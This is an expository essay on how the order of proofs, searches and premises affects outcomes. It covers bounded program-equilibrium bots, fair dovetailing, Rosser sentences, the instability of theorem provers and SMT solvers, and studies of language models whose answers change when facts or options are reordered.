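With an oracle and no limit on proof length, Karl's method shows how DupocBot and CupodBot play against each other, although neither paper presents it this way. In a model of PA where PA is inconsistent, both searches succeed, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. PA therefore can't prove that CupodBot cooperates or that DupocBot defects. Both searches actually fail as a result, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

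This argument doesn't work for programs with a budget, because a search through finitely many proofs is a finite calculation with the same result in every model of PA. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would still defect and CupodBot would still cooperate, but left this an open problem.

A promising but incomplete argument relies on symmetry. CupodBot is DupocBot with C and D swapped, so the two programs should take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it would have proved something false about CupodBot. But swapping the letters in the programs doesn't swap them in the proof system. If the system represents C by 0 and D by 1, a statement about cooperating might have a slightly shorter proof than the matching statement about defecting, and only one of the proofs might fit within the budget.

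Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by constructing a symmetrical proof system:

1. The system is PA with a symbol for each action. An extra axiom says that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which.
2. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives a valid proof of the swapped statement, with exactly the same length.
3. The statements also have to name programs. An ordinary code number contains no action symbols, so the swap would leave it unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues instead build the names out of the action symbols, so that the swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.
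4. DupocBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. If both fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.
5. The searches can't both succeed, because DupocBot would have proved that a defector cooperates. So both fail.

The result holds for every budget, but it depends on the proof system treating the two actions symmetrically. Critch and colleagues had not specified a proof system, and the argument would not apply directly to one that treats the actions differently.

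Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their results in Lean 4, a programming language whose small core program checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. Because Lean checks the proofs, it doesn't matter who wrote them. People still have to check that the ten definitions the results depend on mean what they should.

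The paper also corrects an example about DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough, although Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If DIMCID defects, the premise "I cooperate" is false, so the conditional is true. A short proof that DIMCID defects therefore gives a short proof of the conditional, which makes DIMCID defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that a short proof of DIMCID's defection exists. The conditional is spurious in the same way as the one in the 5-and-10 problem.

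### Programs that try several targets in turn

Search order also matters when a program has more than one target. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, called "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if both encroach. A player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator loses 2.

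A program called CDEBot first looks for a proof that both players will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. If it doesn't, it looks for a proof that both will defect, and defects if it finds one. If both searches fail, it encroaches.

Suppose we give CDEBot an oracle and build a second version that looks for mutual defection first. When two copies of the same version play, a proof that both take the action it looks for first would make both take it, so by Löb's theorem they do. For a game between the two versions, Karl's argument uses a model of PA in which PA is inconsistent. Each program's first search succeeds in that model, so one cooperates and the other defects. Since "both cooperate" and "both defect" are false there, PA proves neither statement, so both programs' searches actually fail and both encroach.

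| Players | What both do | Payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs that try mutual cooperation first | cooperate | 2 |
| Two programs that try mutual defection first | defect | 1 |
| One program of each kind | encroach | 0 |

These results follow from the paper's definitions and Karl's argument, but they are not in the paper itself. All the programs have the same two targets, and both would give a higher payoff than encroaching. The mixed pair gets the worst result in the table only because its programs try the targets in different orders.

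The open problem is to write a version of CDEBot with length limits that achieves mutual cooperation with DupocBot and mutual defection with EUPOD, a program that encroaches unless it proves that its opponent defects. Mutual defection is difficult to achieve because CDEBot defects only after failing to prove mutual cooperation, so EUPOD has to prove that CDEBot's first search fails in order to prove that CDEBot will defect.

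A program can't always do this within the budget of the failed search, as Duclaux and colleagues showed with the program that looks for a proof of its own defection. Giving CDEBot's first search a much smaller budget than EUPOD's might leave room for the longer proof, but Critch and colleagues do not work this out.

The same difficulty can arise even when each program searches for only one proof. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Against DupocBot that search always fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search of up to k symbols fails. That would require the short consistency proofs whose existence is still an open question, so nobody knows whether DupocBot cooperates.

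Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself, and determined the outcome of 69 for large budgets. The other nine, including CupodBot against CIMCIC, another open problem from the 2022 paper, depend on open questions of this kind. CupodBot and CIMCIC may both cooperate, both may defect, or CupodBot may cooperate while CIMCIC defects, depending on which proofs fit within the budget.

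PrudentBot, which is not among the twelve, has the same problem. To cooperate with DupocBot, it must prove that DupocBot defects against a program that always defects, which means proving that DupocBot's search fails against that program. In the version without length limits, PrudentBot can prove this by adding "PA is consistent" to PA, and the two programs cooperate. In the version with a shared budget, they cooperate if the proof of failure fits within the budget, and both defect if it doesn't. The same is true when PrudentBot plays against a copy of itself.

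## Does a fair search schedule remove the dependence on order?

If an agent puts all its effort into one search and that search runs forever, it misses even a very short proof that another search would have found. The standard remedy in computer science is to make the searches take turns. The agent then finds every proof eventually, but which one it finds first still depends on the schedule.

### Taking turns

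Dovetailing means running several searches in alternation, so that none of them waits for another to finish. With two searches, a program can run one step of each in turn. With infinitely many, it can't give every search a step before returning to the first, because that round would never end. It can instead bring in one new search per round:

- Round 1: step 1 of search 1.
- Round 2: step 2 of search 1, then step 1 of search 2.
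- Round 3: step 3 of search 1, step 2 of search 2, then step 1 of search 3.

If each step takes one tick, step j of search i comes in round i + j − 1, at tick

> (i + j − 2)(i + j − 1)/2 + i

Step 5 of search 10, for instance, comes at tick 101.

A schedule is fair if it reaches every step of every search after finitely many ticks. The schedule above is fair. A schedule that waits for search 1 to finish before starting search 2 is unfair if search 1 never ends. A fair schedule can still give one search a thousand steps for every step of another. A single list of proofs can be fair in the same sense. A program that checks proofs from shortest to longest reaches all of them, because there are only finitely many of each length.

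Arntzenius (2025), in *Fair intersection of seekable iterators*, describes the principle of fair search as limiting the work on one branch before switching to the next. He takes the idea from miniKanren, a small language for logic programming. Prolog, an older language, normally explores one branch to the end before trying another, while miniKanren runs one step of the first branch and then swaps the two. *Scheduling Complexity of Interleaving Search* (2022) states this rule formally. *Certified Semantics for Relational Programming* (2020) contains proofs that this search produces all the answers from both branches, and that swapping two top-level branches doesn't change whether the program halts.

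Swapping two clauses in a miniKanren program can change which answer comes first. In *rKanren*, Swords and Friedman ask miniKanren for every value of q, given that q is either true or false. It lists true first, and when they swap the two clauses, it lists false first. The formal meaning of a miniKanren program doesn't depend on this order, as *An Empirical Study of Partial Deduction for miniKanren* (2021) explains, because a complete search eventually finds all the answers. But if a user asks only for the first answer, the order of the clauses can change the result.

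### Two fair schedules, two actions

Suppose search A finds a proof at its third step and search B finds one at its second. The table shows two schedules up to the first proof.

| Tick | Strict alternation, starting with A | Three steps of A for each step of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, step 1 | A, step 1 |
| 2 | B, step 1 | A, step 2 |
| 3 | A, step 2 | **A, step 3: proof** |
| 4 | **B, step 2: proof** | |

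Both schedules are fair, so each would find both proofs if it kept running. The second proof would come at tick 5 under strict alternation and at tick 8 under the other schedule, but an agent that acts on its first proof acts before then. If A proves that the train arrives by noon and B proves that the coach does, the traveller goes by coach under strict alternation and by train under the other schedule. This is a selection effect, since both facts are provable throughout.

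Giving each search an equal number of steps wouldn't make the outcome neutral, because the programmer decides what counts as a step. If someone rewrites search A so that each step does three times as much work, A finds its proof at tick 1 and wins under strict alternation too.

Fairness does not restrict which of the two proofs comes first. A program can start with any finite sequence of steps that keeps each search's own steps in order, then go through all the remaining steps in rounds, and the whole schedule is fair. Fairness is a property of an infinite schedule, and an agent that stops at its first proof uses only a finite part of it. A fair schedule does guarantee that such an agent finds some proof if there is one.

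### An agent that keeps revising

The agent could also keep searching. Suppose it remembers the highest payoff it has proved for any action, and changes its choice whenever it proves a higher one. Suppose too that there are finitely many possible payoffs, that at least one is provable, and that the provable facts are the same under every schedule. The agent then settles on the same payoff in every fair order:

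1. Let u be the highest payoff that is provable for any action. There is one, because there are finitely many payoffs.
2. A fair schedule reaches the proof of u after finitely many ticks.
3. The agent never drops a payoff for a lower one, and no higher one is provable, so it keeps u from then on.

If two actions both have the payoff u, two schedules may still lead to different actions. A fixed tie rule prevents this when there are finitely many actions. With infinitely many payoffs, there may be no highest one. An agent that can prove payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and so on will keep changing its choice forever.

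Logicians have studied this kind of procedure since the 1960s. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, considered machines that answer yes or no and may change their answer finitely many times, with only the last answer counting. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold described an endless sequence of guesses as solving a problem "in the limit" if the guesses are correct from some point on. But as Putnam noted, we can't be sure we have the right answer even when we do.

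The revising agent can't always tell when it has settled on its final choice. Say it has proved a payoff of 5 and is still looking for a proof of 10. However long it has searched, the proof might come at the next tick, and no program can always tell whether a proof will ever come. To see why, take any statement S, and let the agent count 5 as proved from the start and 10 as proved once it finds a proof of S. If the agent could always announce that it had settled, an announcement at 5 would mean that S has no proof. We could then decide for every statement whether PA proves it, which no program can do. The agent can be sure only in special cases, such as when it has already proved the highest payoff on its list.

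An agent that has to choose between two banknotes can't go on revising forever. If it acts at a deadline, the search schedule determines which proofs it finds in time, so the order matters again.

The guarantee also depends on the provable facts staying fixed, so a self-fulfilling effect breaks it. If a new schedule changes what PA proves about the agent, each version of the agent settles on the highest payoff provable about that version, and these payoffs may differ. A perfect search doesn't prevent this. Karl's two players had an oracle and missed no proof, but the order of their checks changed which proofs existed.

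The self-fulfilling effect doesn't always cost the agent money. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that compares every payoff it can prove still takes the $10. It does so because its proof system is sound and its world is simple, not because of the search schedule.

### A sentence about which proof comes first

Benson-Tilsen's derivation of the 5-and-10 problem depends on which proof the agent finds first. Logicians had compared the positions of proofs long before that. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser improved on Gödel's unprovable sentence with a sentence R that amounts to "if R has a proof, then not-R has an earlier one", where "earlier" refers to some fixed numbering of all proofs. *Rosser sentences* (Solovay, 2003) defines such sentences in nearly these words.

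If PA is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes R:

- Suppose PA proves R, and the proof is at position n. PA is consistent, so not-R has no proof. PA can check the first n positions and confirm that none of them is a proof of not-R. It therefore proves that R has a proof and not-R has no earlier one. But that is just not-R, so PA is inconsistent after all.
- Suppose PA proves not-R, and the proof is at position m. PA can check that none of the first m positions is a proof of R. Any proof of R would therefore come after the proof of not-R. PA can prove this too, and it is just R, so again PA is inconsistent.

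Gödel's original sentence needed an assumption stronger than consistency for the second half. Rosser avoided that assumption by comparing two positions, which turns an endless search into a finite check.

Renumbering the proofs doesn't change what is provable, nor does it affect Gödel's sentences, which are all provably equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. But David Guaspari and Robert Solovay proved in 1979 that all Rosser sentences are provably equivalent under some enumerations of proofs and not under others. To study such sentences, they added a new symbol to provability logic. Sasaki and Ohama (2003) explain it in *The provability logic R− introduced by Guaspari and Solovay* as "A has a proof smaller than any proof of B".

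Blanck (2006), in *On Rosser sentences and proof predicates*, constructs an enumeration of each kind. Both follow an ordinary list of proofs until they come to a proof of a Rosser sentence or of the negation of one. This never happens if PA is consistent, but it does happen in nonstandard models of the kind that Karl's argument used. In those models PA "proves" every Rosser sentence and its negation as well, and the enumeration only has to decide which proof comes first:

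- If it treats all Rosser sentences alike, they are all true or all false together. This holds in every model, so PA proves that they are equivalent.
- If it puts one Rosser sentence before its negation and another after its negation, the first is false in that model and the second is true. PA therefore can't prove that they are equivalent.

These enumerations are artificial, and much less is known about ordinary ones. Solovay asked whether all Rosser sentences are equivalent under the exact coding of proofs in Kleene's textbook, and under the one in Shoenfield's. He didn't know either answer, or whether the two answers had to be the same. Three years later, Blanck still listed the question as open for the "usual" ordering, and called that ordering highly arbitrary because a different way of coding sequences would probably change it.

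Later work turned Rosser's comparison into a notion of provability. A statement is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and its negation has no earlier one. If PA is consistent, the Rosser-provable statements are exactly the theorems of PA. PA can't prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense, but according to *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019), it does prove that no contradiction is Rosser-provable. This is because "0 is not 1" has a proof at some definite position, and PA can check that no proof of "0 = 1" comes before it.

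Löb's theorem therefore fails for Rosser provability. PA proves "if 0 = 1 is Rosser-provable, then 0 = 1", but it doesn't prove 0 = 1. The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on two rules: PA can combine a proof of "if S, then T" with a proof of S, and it can verify its own proofs. The 2019 paper states that no form of Rosser provability obeys both. *Rosser provability and normal modal logics* (2018) points out that the first rule holds for some enumerations and fails for others.

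Joel Hamkins asked whether a choice of unprovable sentence has to depend on presentation at all. He wanted a formula ρ that gives, for every axiom φ that is consistent with PA, a sentence ρ(φ) that PA plus φ neither proves nor refutes. If two axioms are provably equivalent, the two resulting sentences should be equivalent too. Kurahashi and Visser (2025), in *Extensional Independence*, show that there is no such formula:

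1. Construct a sentence φ₀ that is equivalent to ρ(φ₀), and a sentence φ₁ that is equivalent to not-ρ(φ₁).
2. PA plus φ₀ proves ρ(φ₀), which is allowed only if PA plus φ₀ is inconsistent. The same goes for φ₁. So PA refutes both sentences, which makes them provably equivalent.
3. But PA then refutes ρ(φ₀) and proves ρ(φ₁), so these two are not equivalent.

The argument uses only axioms that contradict PA. If the condition applies only to consistent axioms, Kurahashi and Visser find a formula that meets it. They also consider theories given as programs that list their theorems. Two programs may list the same theorems in different orders, and no computable rule always picks equivalent unprovable sentences for both.

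### Fairness in working theorem provers

Automatic theorem provers can't use an oracle, so their designers have to consider fairness. Many provers work by saturation. They start with the axioms and the negation of the statement to be proved, all written as simple formulas called clauses, and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction.

Waldmann, Tourret and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Saturation Theorem Proving*, define fairness for these provers. A clause persists if, from some point on, the prover never deletes it. A derivation is fair if every inference from persistent clauses eventually becomes redundant, usually because the prover has performed it. Their example has three clauses:

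- a is related to a.
- Nothing is related to itself.
- If x is related to y, then f(x) is related to y.

The first two clauses contradict each other, and one inference is enough to show it. An unfair prover could ignore the second clause and apply the third forever, deriving that f(a) is related to a, then that f(f(a)) is, and so on. A fair prover eventually finds the contradiction. In general, if the inference rules are complete and the clauses are contradictory, every fair derivation finds a contradiction after finitely many steps, but there is no limit on how many.

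Provers usually achieve fairness by choosing what to work on partly by age. The provers in *Unifying Splitting* use timestamps when they choose the next formula. The prover Vampire keeps one queue with the oldest clauses first and another with the lightest first, and takes clauses from the two in a fixed ratio, such as one old clause for every ten light ones. This is the same kind of schedule as three steps of A for each step of B, and changing the ratio can change which proof the prover finds first.

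### Shuffling the input

The theorem prover Vampire can shuffle its input formulas and randomize many small choices that its programmers made arbitrarily, such as the order in which it stores new clauses. None of this changes the logical content of a problem. With all this randomization on and a limit of about 15 seconds per attempt, Vampire solved 8,720 first-order problems from the standard TPTP library in every run and another 965 in only some runs. Each problem had at least ten runs with different random seeds. The average total was about 9,319, with a standard deviation of about 12, so a gain of a dozen problems from a new technique may be due to chance. Trying every problem a second time with a new seed would solve another 137 on average.

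Organizers and users of provers take this into account. *A Higher-Order Vampire (Short Paper)* (Bhayat and Suda, 2024) reports that the organizers of CASC shuffle the problems so that no prover benefits from how someone happened to write them. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration, reports that input order affects both Vampire and another prover, Prover9. Vampire has an option that puts the input into a standard order first. For Prover9, the advice is to permute the input file and try several times, much as people sample several answers from a language model. A standard order makes the result repeatable but may be a bad one. Trying several orders takes more time but depends less on luck.

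The choice of the next clause can affect the result more than any shuffling of the input. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) trained a neural network to make that choice and kept the rest of Vampire's default configuration. On 5,000 test problems from the Mizar mathematical library, with about 12 seconds each, the number solved rose from 1,543 to 3,101. They shuffled the input during training, to solve more problems and collect more varied proofs, but not in the final test. The learned order did not work well in general, since a network trained on one collection of problems usually did worse on the others than Vampire without a network.

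### Slower, or a different verdict?

A bad order can make a prover slower or make it return a different verdict. Bhayat and Suda distinguish these two effects when they estimate how likely a strategy is to succeed. A run that times out might have succeeded with more time, but a run that gives up, as incomplete strategies sometimes do, would not have. In their example of four runs, one succeeds, one gives up, one times out and the last succeeds later. They count the timed-out run as a failure only up to the moment it stopped, so the final estimate is two successes out of three. The run that gave up still counts as a failure.

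Fairness helps somewhat with timeouts, because a fair and complete search would eventually find a proof if one exists. It doesn't help once a prover has stopped on its own without a proof. In either case, an agent with a deadline has no proof and falls back on its default action.

SMT solvers check whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together, and engineers use them to verify software. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured how the order of the conditions affects running time. They took queries from two kinds of software analysis and from a solver competition, changed only the order of the conditions, and ran about 60,000 variants on two widely used solvers, Z3 and cvc5. They called a query unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if a substantial share of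 its variants, but not nearly all, timed out.

Between 0 and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. The highest share was 29%, for Z3 on hard queries from model checking. Harder queries also tended to vary more. In some cases the original order took nearly sixteen minutes, while the best order took almost no time.

Rewriting every query in a standard form would remove the effect of irrelevant changes, but finding a perfect standard form is computationally hard. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) uses an approximate method that makes solvers significantly more stable on benchmark queries.

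Z3's verdict can also depend on the order. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, trace one cause to the limit that stops Z3 from applying general rules forever. Z3 gives each term a depth. Terms in the input have depth 0, and each rule adds its own weight to the depth of the terms it creates. Z3 doesn't create terms beyond a maximum depth. In a simplified version of their example, the maximum is 3 and the query contains these conditions:

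- f(0) is greater than 0, and f(3) is less than 0.
- A cheap rule, with weight 1: f(x + 1) is greater than f(x).
- An expensive rule, with weight 3: f(x + 2) is greater than f(x).

The conditions contradict each other, because the rule that adds 1 to the depth gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0. If the solver first reaches f(2) by using this rule twice, f(2) has depth 2. Using it again creates f(3) at depth 3, which is allowed, and the solver reports the contradiction. If the solver first reaches f(2) with the rule that adds more depth, f(2) has depth 3. Creating f(3) would then require depth 4, so the solver stops and reports "unknown".

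More time wouldn't help in the second case, because the solver has finished. It also hasn't reported anything false. Depending on the order, a sound solver may prove a contradiction or give up, but it never reports that contradictory conditions can all be true.

The remedy defines a term's depth by its shallowest derivation and lowers the recorded depth whenever the solver finds a shallower one. This is meant to make the procedure confluent, so that an early choice of rule never prevents a result that another choice would have allowed. Cebeci and colleagues tested it on 55 queries known to be unstable, running each in 100 variants with shuffled conditions, renamed variables and new random seeds. With the old method, 27 queries came out as contradictory in some variants and unknown in others. With the new one, only 4 did, and the number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29. Z3 still timed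 out in about a third of the 5,500 runs (1,779, down from 1,813).

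## Do language models answer differently when the same facts are reordered?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Reordering the facts in its prompt can change its answer from right to wrong, which cannot happen with a sound solver.

In 2024, language models often answered differently when the same facts were reordered, and this still happens with newer models. The size of the effect depends on which orders an experiment compares and whether it measures average accuracy or changes in individual answers.

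### Premises in the order of the proof

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four models logic problems written with made-up words. Each problem listed facts such as "Alice is kone" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz", and the model had to prove a conclusion that followed from them. A proof counted as correct only if every step was valid.

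The rules came in five orders, from the order in which the proof uses them (forward) to the exact reverse. The table shows three of these orders for proofs that need 12 rules.

| Model | Forward | Unrelated to the proof | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

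Reordering the rules lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The two weakest models solved few problems with 12 rules in any order, but on shorter proofs their accuracy fell from over 65% to below 25%. Adding rules that the proof didn't need made the effect larger.

The most common error was to invent a fact. The models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared in the prompt, and when the next rule did not apply yet, they often made up the facts it required. PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5% of the forward problems and 30% of the reversed ones.

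Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school maths problems. In one of them, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. He ends up with 240 bills. All four models solved this version, but they all failed when the sentence about the lost bills was moved to just before the question. The moved sentence still said that he lost them while getting home. In the answer printed in the paper, the model subtracts the 10 bills at the end and gets 290.

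GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on these problems fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. A typical reordering probably lowers accuracy less than this, because Chen and colleagues had a program try one order after another until a model failed.

### Comparing one random order with another

Those four models are now obsolete, but order effects persist in newer ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports tests of four newer models on problems about whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. Shuffling the conditions from their generated order significantly changed performance on every type of problem. It improved performance on one type. The suggested reason is that related conditions had been next to each other, forming a misleading pattern that led the models to commit to a wrong structure early.

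Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, seem to have found a much smaller effect. Their prompts describe a line of 4 to 1,024 people in sentences such as "James is in front of Andrew", and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Reversing the wording of every sentence, as in "Andrew is behind James", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

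The 1.4-point difference is consistent with the 30-point drops. Jiang and Zhai's original sentences were already in random order, so their experiment compared one random order with another. Averaged over enough problems, two random orders must give the same accuracy, however strongly order affects a model. Chen and colleagues compared random orders with the order that follows the proof.

A mistake in an earlier version of Jiang and Zhai's generator shows how much a helpful order can matter. Each prompt also lists everyone's name, and the generator had listed the names in the same order as the line, which revealed the answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% with the names shuffled, although nobody had trained it to use the clue.

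Changing the word order within sentences, rather than the order of the facts, can also lower accuracy. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged phrases within the sentences of maths problems in Hindi and Malayalam, which both have flexible word order. With no worked examples in the prompt, the reordering lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the Hindi problems from 84.0% to 73.6%.

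### How average accuracy hides changed answers

If reordering the facts turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. To detect these changes, we have to compare the answers to each question. Per-item agreement does this by measuring the share of questions that get the same answer in both orders.

Suppose three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions in two orders:

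| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Right only in the first order | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Right only in the second order | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong in both orders | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| **Accuracy in each order** | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Per-item agreement** | **100%** | **80%** | **60%** |

A model's accuracy in each order does not determine how often its two results agree. Jiang and Zhai write R for the share of questions that a model gets right in both orders, D for the share it gets wrong in both, and U for the share it gets right in only one. Average accuracy is R + U/2, while agreement is R + D. GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% on the original prompts and 93.2% on the reshuffled ones, so its agreement could be anywhere from 86.3% to 99.9%.

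The measured agreement was 92.6%. Some of the disagreement is unrelated to order, because these models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently the second time. Jiang and Zhai therefore sent each original prompt twice as a control. Agreement in the table is measured against the first answer to the original prompt.

| What changed | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 agreement | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 agreement |
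|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Order of the sentences | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| Wording of every sentence | 84.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| Both | 84.1% | 79.7% | 82.9% | 81.2% |

Reshuffling the facts lowered agreement by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.6 for GPT-5, compared with sending the same prompt again. The largest difference for any GPT model tested was 7.9 points. So order mattered in this test, but less than wording did. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

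Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent. When Jiang and Zhai switched off four small components of Qwen3-8B, agreement between its answers to original and reworded prompts rose from 81% to 93%, but its accuracy on the original prompts fell from 64.5% to 59%.

Letting a model reason for longer makes its answers much more consistent. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to 99.4% of the questions after both rewording and reshuffling, for lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original prompts and 65% on the altered ones. The altered prompts in the 2,048-person test also used a different pattern of rewording, so the length of the line may not be the only cause of the gap.

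### Fallacies that depend on the order

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? About 60% of people say yes, but this doesn't follow, because John may have the queen instead. One explanation, the erotetic theory of reasoning, is that people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers and the second premise as settling it. If they hear about Sally's king first, they don't yet have a question for it to settle.

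In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) generated 383 problems that should trigger human-like fallacies and gave them to 38 models. Reversing the order of the premises corrected 68% of GPT-4.5-preview's fallacies, half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 20% of Gemma 3 27B's. The effect was statistically significant for most models.

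These percentages leave out any correct answers that became fallacies when the premises were reversed. A model that answers partly at random would also lose some of its fallacies on a second attempt, even with the premises in the same order. The significance tests seem to leave out new fallacies too. If GPT-4.5-preview's fallacies fell from 25 to 8 and no new ones appeared, that would give both the 68% and almost exactly the published test score. The results show that many fallacies are unstable, but they don't show that reversing the premises makes a model more logical overall.

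Order also affects how models reason with rules that have exceptions. From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", we can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, though we would withdraw this on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on such inferences, including some with the order of the premises reversed. Without worked examples in the prompt, models usually did better on the Tweety inference when the specific fact came first, but with examples they often did better when the general rule came first.

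For a second kind of inference ("Adults have driving licences, Mary has none, so Mary is not an adult"), the effect of order depended on the model. GPT-4o did better when the specific fact came first, while GPT-4 Turbo did worse, with one version scoring below chance. Averaging over models can therefore hide an order effect, just as averaging over questions can.

### Why the order matters inside the model

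When most language models process a word, they can use the words before it but not the words after it. When "If A, then B" comes before "If B, then C", the model can connect the two rules as soon as it reads the second. In the opposite order, it reads "If B, then C" before it has any information about what might lead to B, and has to make the connection later. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results. Another is that models learn a bias toward forward arguments from their training texts, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

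The network also receives information about the position of each word, so the same facts in a new order are a different input. The design does not guarantee that the model will give the same output.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) describes a more specific mechanism, based on the internal states of three small models. The prompts list facts such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." Zhou recorded how the model's state changed when the question switched from what Alice eats to what Bob eats, and averaged this change over many lists with different names and foods. The average was a direction in the model's internal space that might mean either "Bob" or "the second fact".

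Zhou tested this on new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. Zhou asked each model about one person and added the direction that should move it from that person's fact to another one. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the food from the intended fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 53.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 36.2%. Random directions of the same length almost never had this effect. So these models look up a fact at least partly by the order in which it was mentioned.

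Language models count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases, the model's state after a question about Carol was closer to the usual state for a second fact than to the usual state for a third.

The first fact on a list was the easiest to reach in this way. Facts in the middle were harder to reach because their internal "addresses" lie close together. Zhou suggests that this may help explain why reordering premises changes a model's reasoning. That is plausible, but these experiments only required the model to look up one fact, and a proof has to combine several.

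Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that good models represent the order of facts internally. Tao gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters problems such as this one: if F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, what is G(F(3))? Each of the three difficulty levels had 100 problems in 50 orders. Tao then measured how distinctly each model represented the different orders, relative to how much its internal states varied between problems in the same order.

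The models that solved more problems tended to represent the orders more distinctly. The rank correlations were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62, though the last was no longer clear after correcting for model size. This would make sense if models find facts by position, because a model that couldn't distinguish positions would also have trouble finding the facts. But these are only correlations, and the measure may pick up superficial traces of position that the models don't use in their reasoning.

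In Tao's title, "order-invariant answers" means the correct answers, which are the same in every order. The models' own answers may still have varied, since Tao reports accuracy averaged over all the orders, not how consistently the models answered each item across them.

### From answers to choices

An AI agent often has to choose an item from a list, such as a tool to use or a button to click. The order of the list usually comes from a software registry or the layout of a web page, and nobody picked it with the decision in mind.

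Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, measured how often shuffling the options changed the choices of "System One" models, which choose an option in a single step without writing any text. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so any change must come from the order. Shuffling changed 13.2% of its answers on average over five benchmarks. The figure was 5.9% for sorting bank customers' questions into 20 categories, and 27.7% for difficult exam questions with ten options.

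The effect grows with the number of options. In the banking task, shuffling changed 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers when there were two options and 17% when there were twenty. The effect also depends on the model's confidence, which Huang and colleagues measured by asking about each option separately. With twenty options, shuffling changed more than a third of the answers when confidence was lowest, but only 7% when the model was almost certain.

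They also kept the model's three most probable options in place and shuffled only the rest, which the model had given almost no probability. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, as if the travel program chose between the train and the coach based on where the ferry appeared in the timetable. Shuffling only the top three options changed 14%.

Anyone who controls the order of a list can therefore influence the choice. The maker of Jev, another System One model, warns that models tend to favour the first option and advises users to reorder the list and check whether the answer stays the same.

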